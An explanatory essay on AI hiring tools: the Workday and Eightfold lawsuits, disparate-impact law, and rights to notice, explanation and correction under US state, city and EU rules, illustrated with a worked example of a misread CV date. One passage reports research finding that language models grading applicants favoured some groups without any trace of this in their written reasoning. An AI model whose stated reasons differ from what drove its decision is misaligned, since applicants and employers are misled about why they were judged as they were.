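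Employers can calculate impact ratios from their own records if they know which group each applicant belongs to. Jobindex stopped asking job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer many people's gender from their first names to find out whether recruiters approached women less often. Their method was about 99% accurate for the names it could classify, but employers have no comparable way to infer who is disabled.

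## Legal responsibility for discriminatory screening

American law is fairly clear that an employer remains liable for discrimination in hiring even if it hands the work to someone else. Still, both the employer and the software vendor may deny responsibility when a screening program puts a protected group at a disadvantage, since the employer didn't build the program and the vendor didn't reject anybody. Arshon Harper sued Sirius XM Radio after it rejected him for about 150 IT jobs. He claimed that the company's iCIMS screening software had marked him down because of his race, possibly using his zip code and places of study as stand-ins (Backaitis, 2025, *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Lawsuits Are About to Explode*).

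A win for Harper would not oblige other iCIMS customers to change anything, but a successful claim against a vendor could change the software for all its customers. That is why *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a vendor alone, has drawn so much attention. Almost four years after the case began, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The main rulings so far have been about who may sue, under which laws, and whether they may sue as a group.

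### Mobley's complaint

Employers use software from Workday, a Californian company, to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that he sued Workday on 21 February 2023.

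Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard with much the same requirements as the one he was already doing there on contract.

Mobley's hundred rejections are a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of discrimination, because their likelihood depends on how competitive the jobs were. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said that more than 356 million applications passed through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one person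 in 2,700 would send 100 applications and get no offer. At Ashby's rate of one hire per 291 applications, 71% of people would send 100 applications without being hired. Neither average necessarily fits the jobs Mobley wanted. The email at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a computer rejected him, but an employer's knock-out rule could have done that without AI.

### When a vendor counts as an employer

Federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. According to the law firm Proskauer, he refiled the next month with two more theories, including that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The EEOC supported him and, according to Workforce Bulletin, argued that Workday was both an employment agency and the employers' agent.

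On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory. Her reasoning, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), has four steps:

1. The discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer.
2. A company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates to it something employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.
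3. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this, because its software recommended some applicants and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria.
4. Workday could therefore be liable as an employer.

The third step protects the makers of ordinary office software. Lin explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent because its program takes no part in choosing. The same distinction would apply to the payroll employer whose software deducts points for a career of more than 25 years. Only the employer would be responsible if a manager entered that rule, but the vendor might be liable too if its model derived the rule from past hires.

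Workday argued that the law makes employers liable for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin answered with a hypothetical vendor that secretly filters out graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that knew nothing about the filter could not be guilty of intentional discrimination, and on Workday's reading the vendor would not be liable either. The employer could still face a disparate impact claim, which does not depend on what it knew. But it would be odd if the vendor, the only party that acted deliberately, were the only one that could not be held liable.

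Lin ruled only that Workday could be liable as an agent if Mobley proved his factual allegations, which a judge has to assume are true at that stage of a case. She rejected the employment agency theory for good, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is different from intending them, but said he could ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerged. This left his claims that the tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability.

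### The age collective

The federal age discrimination law lets people sue together in a collective action, which includes only those who sign up. Lin gave preliminary approval to one on 16 May 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The action was open to people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020, if its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them but not recommended them. The AI's result also had to have reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection.

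Lin reasoned that the central question, whether the AI has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, has the same answer for everyone in the group. If the AI does have this impact, they all competed at a disadvantage, including poor candidates and those whose prospective employers paid little attention to the score. For the same reason, an applicant could ask the court to stop the practice without showing that they were qualified for the job, though Lin accepted that qualifications could affect compensation.

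Workday objected that it doesn't recommend applicants, so none could have been denied a recommendation. Lin pointed to a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. She held that a "low" rating could count as being denied a recommendation, but left the two sides to work out whether a "fair" or "good" rating did too.

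Preliminary approval is easy to get. It only lets the plaintiffs notify other people who might join, and the defendant can challenge the group again once both sides have gathered evidence. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and that the notice might invite hundreds of millions of claims. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". In July 2025 she refused to remove some workers from the group (Elletson, 2025, *Workday Can't Shrink Collective Action Alleging AI Hiring Bias*). The radio station KCCR carried the lawyers' notice, which gave applicants until 7 March 2026 to join. More than 15,000 did, which is a lot for a lawsuit but far fewer than the hundreds of millions Workday had said were possible.

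### Age claims, California law and an early appeal

Three rulings in 2026 settled which laws the plaintiffs could use, at least in Lin's court. On 6 March she held that the age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims. Workday had argued that Congress tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants, and that two federal appeals courts had ruled against applicants. It also argued that a 2017 decision in the applicants' favour was no longer valid after the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not defer to government agencies on ambiguous statutes. According to HR Dive (2026), Lin answered that the 2017 decision had not relied on such deference, and that she could still find the EEOC's view persuasive.

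*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, by the employment lawyer Bussing, underrates the age question when it sums up the March ruling as "not much, carry on". The two appeals courts' decisions bind federal judges in six states, including Illinois and Florida, so an applicant's chance of bringing the same claim depends on where they sue. If the appeals court above Lin eventually sided with the other two, the federal age claim would fail, and so would the collective of 15,000. Workday wanted that court to decide the question at once, but Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July that Lin had refused because a mid-case appeal would not advance the case. Workday can still appeal at the end.

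In the rest of the March ruling, Lin dismissed the claims under California's discrimination law because the complaint did not connect the plaintiffs' rejections with California. Bussing correctly predicted that the plaintiffs would rewrite the complaint, and on 22 June Lin let the claims proceed. The new complaint alleged that Workday designs and controls its tools from its California headquarters and that the screening is carried out from there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that the June ruling covers people outside California who apply for jobs in other states and countries.

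The June ruling may matter more to vendors than the March one. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, under which an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to show first that one of Workday's customers broke the law.

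Lin also revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. She had dismissed it in March because the complaint did not explain how software could discriminate because of a physical illness. The plaintiffs now allege that it can detect signs such as medical leave or gaps in employment. They have not yet had to prove that Workday's software does this. Lin dismissed a separate claim about Asian American applicants, without ruling on its merits, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

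### One practice or thousands of decisions

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. A class can include everyone who fits its description, even if they never sign up, so the test is stricter than the one Mobley passed in 2025. Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

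| Question | The applicants' argument | Workday's argument |
|---|---|---|
| What is the practice? | Workday's AI recommendations are a single practice | Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch are separate features, which two companies built and trained on different data |
| Who controls it? | Workday designs and runs the AI | Each customer switches features on and configures them |
| Who decides? | The AI takes part in the decision by scoring and ranking people | Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject |
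| Whom did it affect? | Everyone the AI scored competed at the same disadvantage | For the great majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI scored them |
| How can a court tell? | Statistics can show the overall effect | It would have to examine each job separately |

Workday makes a good point about separate features. Suppose one feature recommends 30% of younger applicants and 21% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.7, while another recommends 30% of both. If each feature scores the same number of people from each age group, the combined rates are 30% and 25.5%, and the ratio is 0.85. Treating all the applicants as one group would either hide the first feature's effect or let people whom the second feature treated equally share in a claim. This justifies dividing the applicants by feature, but it doesn't require 15,000 individual lawsuits.

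Customer settings are less of an obstacle. The pymetrics records suggest that customising a vendor's software does not necessarily make its results independent, though Workday's features may behave differently. Lin's definition of the collective already excludes the extreme case, applicants whom the software judged only by the employer's own criteria. She also compared Workday's customers to the regions of a national company, where one policy can be unlawful overall even if some regions show no effect. The comparison is imperfect because a company's regions share one management, unlike Workday's 11,500 customers.

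The argument that employers make the decisions is much weaker if their recruiters never open the low-scoring applications. Workday told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". Yet Mobley's complaint quoted a promise on Workday's website to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". A customer with full control could still choose to let the software do this.

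Lin has scheduled a hearing on both filings for 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, though few would find it worth paying lawyers and statisticians over one lost job. If she lets the groups stand, the plaintiffs would still have to prove discrimination. They must also persuade her that their lawyers can handle the case. In January she said the evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360.

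### Why applicants struggle to prove they were scored

To show that the AI harmed them, an applicant has to establish that the employer had turned on a relevant feature, that the feature scored their application poorly, and that the employer received the score or the software acted on it. Rejection emails normally don't include any of this information.

Applicants' guesses about whether AI rejected them are also unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. On those figures, fewer than one in five of the employers could have used the features. This helps Workday because it suggests that many people who blame its AI are mistaken, but it does not show that the AI treated applicants fairly at the 112 employers that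 had enabled a feature.

The records exist, but applicants do not have them. Workday stores the applications, and it told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features. Its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to. An applicant must therefore sue before learning whether they have grounds to. Reuters reported that, according to experts, this uncertainty and the difficulty of suing over new technology may explain why there have been so few cases.

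Even a complete list of scores would not show whether older applicants got worse ones, because employers rarely ask applicants their age. Workday says that the plaintiffs' data does not include ages, that their expert therefore did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused any disparity. If so, the age claim has a serious weakness. In 2025, Lin had suggested estimating applicants' ages from graduation years or length of experience. Such estimates will misclassify some people, such as those who went to university late, but they can be accurate enough to compare large groups.

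Workday also has the results of its own bias tests, and tells reporters that it tests its products rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the data, but according to Law360 the court ruled by 1 June that attorney-client privilege protects it. Workday is entitled to rely on privilege, and doing so does not imply that the results were bad, but people who cannot see the tests should give its assurance little weight.

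### The federal retreat

The EEOC can investigate and sue employers, which would spare applicants some of this work. Burrows describes a disparate impact case in which the agency won relief in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already driven trucks successfully.

The federal government has since turned against such cases. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 aimed to eliminate disparate impact from civil rights enforcement and told federal agencies to give it low priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the EEOC guidance on AI hiring tools, which the agency had cited in support of Mobley, had disappeared. In 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate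 impact guidelines violate the Constitution.

According to Burrows, the Justice Department reasons that the law pushes employers to favour some groups over others. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results might well be tempted to even them out by race or sex. Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer may keep a job-related requirement unless a less discriminatory alternative exists. She is persuasive about what the law requires, but employers may still be tempted, because proving that a requirement is job-related costs money and may fail. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it backed Mobley, so she is also defending her own record.

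Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, because neither the order nor the opinion repeals a statute. Mobley went to court after the EEOC had dismissed his complaint, and Lin certified the age collective three weeks after Trump signed the order. Applicants do lose the help of a public body with the power to demand records and the money to pay for a case. A Supreme Court decision that adopted the Justice Department's constitutional argument would be a greater danger to them, because it would stop private claims as well.

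### States that have gone the other way

Several states have strengthened their own rules. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that, since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. In March 2026, HR Dive expected that law to take effect at the end of June, but Mills reports that the state replaced it in May.

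California's Civil Rights Council issued regulations on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. They confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers software that screens or ranks applicants, and that a company can be an employer's agent when it performs a traditional hiring function through such software. Plaintiffs in California can therefore cite the regulations as well as Lin's rulings to argue that a vendor is an employer's agent. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years. This could ease one of the problems in Mobley's case, because any score should still be on record if an applicant sues two years after a rejection.

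Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by citing their use of automated hiring technology. Governor Ned Lamont signed the law, SB 5, on 27 May. It covers any program whose score, ranking or recommendation is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so an employer could not avoid it merely by having a person approve the software's choices. Mills calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. Blaming the software was already a poor defence elsewhere, though, because federal courts had long held that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. Lin found nothing in the statutes that treats delegation to software differently.

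The Connecticut law may have more effect on testing. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias tests when it judges a claim, though good results do not guarantee protection. California's regulations also make such testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence. An employer that wants credit for its tests will have to produce them, so it cannot also claim, as Workday did, that they are privileged.

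## Secrecy: notice, explanation and correction

Most rejected applicants will never sue, but they may want to know whether software screened them, why it rejected them or what information it held about them, and they may want to correct that information. People often call all of this "transparency", but an employer can satisfy one of these wishes without satisfying the others.

### One wrong date

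Suppose Ruth applies for the payroll job. She has worked in payroll since March 2016, and her CV gives the start date of her present job as "03/16". The parser reads this as 16 March of the current year, so the software credits her with a few months' experience instead of ten years. She scores 20 for experience, 80 for software skills and 70 for adaptability. With the employer's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her match score is 10 + 24 + 14 = 48. The employer accepts every applicant who scores above 60. With the right date, she would have scored 80 for experience and 78 overall.

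A notice that the employer uses AI would not have saved her from rejection. It comes before anything has gone wrong and has nothing to do with dates. At most, it might have prompted her to send a plainer CV or to ask questions afterwards.

An explanation might have helped if it had been specific enough. "Other candidates were a closer match" would have been true but useless. "Too little payroll experience" would have made her suspicious, and "less than one year of payroll experience" would have shown her the mistake.

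The CV the applicant sent is correct, but the record that the parser made from it contains a mistake. Seeing her data would have helped her only if it included that record.

Correcting the date would help Ruth get this job only if the employer rescored her while the job was still open. It could also help with later applications if the vendor keeps the record, as pymetrics kept people's game results for 330 days.

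So Ruth mainly needs to see the parsed record and correct it quickly. Someone who lost ten points for a gap in employment has no error to correct, and would need an explanation to find out that a rule deducts points for gaps.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

On 20 January 2026, two American applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the Californian software vendor Eightfold AI, seeking some of these rights under a law from 1970. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for jobs at PayPal, Microsoft and Netflix and got no interviews. Bhaumik applied to Microsoft for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. The employers used Eightfold's software.

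Kistler and Bhaumik allege in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold gives each applicant a match score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and that employers typically look only at those near the top. Their account of how the score works comes largely from a post by an Eightfold engineer. A language model first compares the meaning of the CV with that of the job description, so it can recognise similar work under different job titles. The program then calculates features such as shared skills, career progression, seniority and resemblance to people who have done the job well. Finally, it combines these into a prediction, using tens of millions of past applications whose outcomes are known. A mistake like the one in Ruth's record could distort the program's estimate of her seniority in the second step.

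The plaintiffs' allegations about where Eightfold gets its data are not all equally well supported. According to the complaint, the company's privacy policy confirms that it draws on LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, as well as employers' data and its own store of earlier applications. The plaintiffs also allege that it collected their location data, internet activity and cookies, but only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet prove. Their description of the score does not list location or browsing among its features.

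They also quote the policy on inferences about applicants' "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". The wording is weak evidence of what the program infers, because it closely follows a category in California's privacy statute that companies routinely copy into their policies.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) is best known for credit reports, but it also covers background checks on job applicants. Under the act, a "consumer report" is information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and that someone uses or expects to use to decide eligibility for credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply such reports to others. Kistler and Bhaumik say that the match score is part of such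 a report and that Eightfold is such an agency. If the courts agree, the act would require several things:

1. The employer tells the applicant, in a separate document, that it will obtain a report, and gets their permission.
2. The employer certifies to the vendor that it has done this and will follow the remaining rules. Only then may the vendor supply the report.
3. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer gives them a copy and a summary of their rights, with time to respond.
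4. The vendor takes reasonable steps to make its reports as accurate as possible, shows people their files on request, and investigates anything they dispute.

The third step would help Ruth most because it comes before the rejection. But if the report contained only a score of 2.5, she would still not know about the wrong date. To find it, she would have to ask the vendor for her file, including the sources of its information. The act allows an agency to leave "risk scores or predictors" out of that file, so Ruth might need both the report and the file to see the wrong date and the score it produced.

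### Why the claim needs no proof of bias

CDF Labor Law's *AI Lawsuit Pushes the Boundaries of AI Litigation* (2026) contrasts the case with most AI litigation, which is about biased algorithms. If the score is a consumer report, Eightfold broke the law by supplying it without the employer's certification, even if every score was accurate and every group of applicants did equally well. Kistler and Bhaumik therefore don't need the statistics on age and race that Mobley's case depends on. A win would also change less, because Eightfold could comply with the act and go on scoring people as before.

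The plaintiffs would also have to prove that the violations were wilful to receive the act's damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, which do not require proof of financial loss. For a million applicants with one violation each, that would be between $100 million and $1 billion. However, the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a company does not act wilfully if it follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of the act. No court had clearly settled whether a company selling this kind of software is a consumer reporting agency, so Eightfold could lose on that question and still avoid these damages. The complaint also cites a Californian law that provides a fixed $10,000 per person, but not in class actions.

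In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information applicants provide. This is a good argument if the software analyses only the application. An employer that reads its own applications has not bought a report on anyone, and using software on a vendor's server to read them doesn't obviously change that.

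The argument is weaker if Eightfold adds a person's LinkedIn profile or their earlier applications to other companies, because it then gives the employer information the applicant did not provide. It matters less that Eightfold trained its model on more than a billion facts about other people's careers, because those facts are not about Kistler. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests that a tool's output looks more like a consumer report the further the tool goes beyond organising dates and job titles and into judging a candidate's qualities.

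Federal guidance once gave the plaintiffs more support. Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) describes a circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the act often governs scores that employers obtain from third parties. The plaintiffs rely on the circular in their complaint, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025, eight months before they sued. They can still use its reasoning, but a judge now has less reason to defer to it.

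Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court on 2 March 2026, according to the training company AI CERTs. Federal courts require a concrete injury, so the plaintiffs may have to show that the missing paperwork harmed them. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the main question as undecided on 1 October.

### New York City: an audit and a notice

Laws written for hiring software differ from the FCRA, and some give a rejected applicant very little. New York City's Local Law 144 is the oldest of the broad ones. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, the law took effect on 1 January 2023 and the city began enforcing it on 5 July that year. An employer may use a covered automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the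 results. The employer must also notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool and list the qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

Ruth would receive the notice and could look up the audit, which consists mainly of impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. A tool that misread dates equally often for every group could have perfect ratios. She could also ask what types of data the tool collects and where they come from, but the law gives her no right to an explanation of her rejection or to a correction.

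Many applicants don't even get the notice. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer initially decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no notice therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool is exempt.

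The city's own reviews also missed many potential violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the enforcement "ineffective". The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the figures don't show that half the companies broke the law.

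The department also handled complaints badly. Even a well-run complaint system would be a poor safeguard, because applicants who haven't been told about the software don't know they have anything to complain about. Applicants were often unaware that AI tools screened them, according to a summary from the comptroller's office that the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

Mills reports that the department has investigated employers on its own initiative since January 2026 and has issued its first real fines. The claim needs better support, because the article names no employer that paid a fine and mistakenly cites a Connecticut law by the number of Colorado's AI act.

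### Illinois: notice, with more for video interviews

Since 1 January 2026 Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in recruitment or hiring decisions. The requirement comes from the same amendment to the state's Human Rights Act that prohibits discriminatory uses of AI. It does not give Ruth a right to an explanation of her result or to a copy of the parsed record.

An older Illinois law, in force since 2020, goes further for recorded video interviews that AI analyses. Before the interview, the employer must explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it assesses, and must get the applicant's consent. Afterwards, the applicant can have the video deleted. The explanation only has to cover the tool in general. If the software transcribed an applicant's answers wrongly, the employer would have told them beforehand that it assessed, say, communication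 skills, but would not have to show them the transcript.

### Colorado: an explanation after the rejection

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law on 14 May, before the older law had taken effect, as the employment law firm Ogletree notes. The new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires employers to give notice before they use software that materially influences a hiring decision. A prominent link near the application form is enough. If an employer rejects the applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. It must also explain how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the software used.

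That might not tell Ruth why she failed. An employer could write that software had scored her application and that the score had contributed to the rejection, without mentioning the date.

Draft rules that the state's attorney general published on 11 August would close this gap. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the employer would have to give the principal reasons specifically, along with any personal data, inferences, scores or missing information that led to the decision. Ruth's letter would then have to mention her recorded experience. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that employers therefore could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the reasons behind an individual result. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated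 Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a revised draft for September and a hearing for 26 October. How much applicants learn depends heavily on whether these provisions survive in the final rules, which the act requires by 1 January 2027.

The act also lets applicants correct false or materially inaccurate personal data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Ruth could correct her start date but could not insist that she deserved more than 70 for adaptability. It is less clear whether she could demand to see the data first, because Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants and the new act's only express exception is for corrections. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), also describes a right to request the data. That is the sensible reading, since people can rarely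 correct a record they haven't seen.

The act has two further weaknesses. First, it exempts a tool that only summarises or organises information for a person to review. If the parser put Ruth's wrong date into a summary, and a recruiter rejected her after reading it, the act might give her no rights at all. Second, only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and until 2030 an employer will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. By then the job will probably have gone to someone else.

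### California and Europe: rights over personal data

California and the European Union address this problem through privacy law. California's privacy statute already lets applicants ask larger businesses to disclose and correct the personal information they hold about them. The business normally has 45 days to respond. Ruth could use these rights to see and correct the parsed date, which is plainly information about her, whether or not a person made the decision.

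Regulations that California approved in September 2025 add rules for automated decisions. From 1 January 2027, businesses that already use software to make hiring decisions must give notice before using it and, on request, explain the logic that produced a person's result and how they used that result. These extra rules apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, a narrower test than Colorado's. They would not cover a recruiter who properly reviewed Ruth's application but trusted the date on the screen. Ruth would still have her ordinary rights to see and correct the date.

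In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month, and have mistakes corrected. Personal data can include opinions as well as facts. In a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, and a match score seems little different. The court also said that the right of correction does not let candidates change wrong answers after the exam. Ruth could therefore see her score and correct her date, but she could not use the right of correction to reopen a judgement she disliked.

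The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The court explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the system had used and how, in a form they could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

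For Ruth, that could be a single sentence saying that with a start date of 2016 she would have scored 78 instead of 48, and passed. British law has a similar right of access, although the 2025 ruling does not bind British courts.

| Law | Told that AI is used | Told why she failed | Sees the recorded date | Can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes | No | No, only types and sources of data | No |
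| Illinois | Yes | No | No | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | Only the software's role, unless the final rules add reasons | Probably, on request | Yes |
| California, automated-decision rules from January 2027 | If software largely replaces human judgement | On the same condition, on request | Yes, on request | Yes |
| European Union | If the decision is automated | On the same condition, on request | Yes, on request | Yes |
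| FCRA, if Kistler and Bhaumik are right | No, only that the employer will obtain a report | Not directly | Before rejection if the report shows it, otherwise on request | Yes |

Of these laws, only the FCRA would give Ruth a copy of the report before the employer rejected her. Under the others that allow correction, she would usually find the mistake weeks after the rejection, and none of them requires an employer to keep the job open until then.

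### Trade secrets

Vendors object that explanations could reveal how their products work. For a simple score, they could. Suppose Ruth and Dana, the applicant whose table the parser lost, each received a letter listing all three marks and the total. Writing a for the weight of experience and b for that of software skills, they would have

20a + 80b + 70(1 − a − b) = 48,

80a + 40b + 70(1 − a − b) = 66.

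The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for adaptability. Two letters would reveal the employer's whole formula.

Two letters would reveal far less about a large model with thousands of features. Neither applicant needs the formula. Ruth's start date is her own information, and she can learn that the software recorded it wrongly without learning how much weight the software gives it. So the objection is a reason to limit what an explanation contains, but a poor reason to withhold the applicant's own record.

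The laws differ on who judges a claim of secrecy. Colorado lets the employer withhold a trade secret if it tells the applicant it has done so. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice required a company in a dispute to give the supposedly secret information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The European method is slower but protects better against exaggerated claims, because someone other than the company examines the material.

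### Gaming the tool

Employers also worry that applicants who know how a tool works will write whatever scores well. This is a reasonable concern about some disclosures. If an employer revealed that the word "leadership" added five points, applicants would add it whether or not they had led anyone, and the word would soon be useless for comparing them. But some applicants who learned that the job required a payroll certificate might go and earn one, which would make them better candidates.

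Telling Ruth which date the software recorded gives her hardly any opportunity for this, because she already knows when she started work. She could lie when asking for a correction, but she could also have lied on her CV, and the employer can check by asking for a payslip or calling her manager. Timing also matters, because reasons given after a vacancy closes cannot change that result, though they can still help people who apply later through the same tool.

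### Reasons that are not the real cause

A harder problem is that an explanation can sound right and be wrong. When a language model grades an application, the reasons it writes may not match what influenced the grade. Karvonen and Marks found that some models favoured Black and female candidates, but found no trace of the preference in the models' written reasoning. An employer that copied such reasoning into a rejection letter could unknowingly mislead the applicant.

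A better method is to change one fact and run the program again. Correcting the date in Ruth's record raises her score by 0.5 × (80 − 20) = 30 points, from 48 to 78, which shows that the mistake decided the result. Since language models can grade the same application differently each time, an employer using one would need to repeat both runs several times and compare the averages. If the cut-off is a place in the ranking, the employer would also need the other applicants' scores.

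Even with this method, the employer chooses which fact to change. Suppose the cut-off had been 50. With 90 for software skills instead of 80, Ruth would have scored 10 + 27 + 14 = 51 and passed. The employer could truthfully tell her that slightly better software skills would have got her through. She might then pay for a course she didn't need, and the next employer to use the record would still see March as the start date for her job as a payroll administrator. She could catch the mistaken date only by seeing it in the record.

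## Human decision: when a person has really decided

A recruiter who read Ruth's CV would probably have understood "03/16" as March 2016, and Ruth would never have had to look for the mistake herself. Some people who object to AI screening go further and say that employers owe every applicant a human decision. They argue that a person can catch mistakes that software makes, and that, as a matter of respect, someone who has asked for a job deserves another person's attention, even if the answer is no.

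*Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (2026), an article from EURES, the EU's employment service, describes a job seeker in Vienna who felt "dehumanised" by an AI interview. The software mistook short pauses for the end of an answer, made errors in the transcript and answered the applicant's questions by reciting the company's "About Us" page. Better software could fix all these faults, but it would not help an applicant who objects that nobody at the company was listening.

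If accuracy is the only reason to want a person to decide, employers can rely on software alone once it makes fewer mistakes, but not if respect for applicants matters too. Psychologists who study procedural justice (how people judge the fairness of a process, as distinct from its result) have found some support for the view that respect matters. In studies since the 1970s, people who had a say felt less unfairly treated even when it did not improve their result or came too late to change it. But few studies of hiring had varied the process and the error rate separately, so it was hard to tell whether applicants cared about how the decision was made or how often it was wrong.

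### A choice between two hiring systems

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, varied them separately. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific, an online survey panel, and showed each of them eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems. For each pair, the job seekers said which system they would prefer to face. The systems differed in six features, which the researchers set at random:

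- who decides: AI alone, a person choosing among applicants who passed an AI screen, or a person who receives AI suggestions
- the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects: 10%, 20% or 30%
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out)
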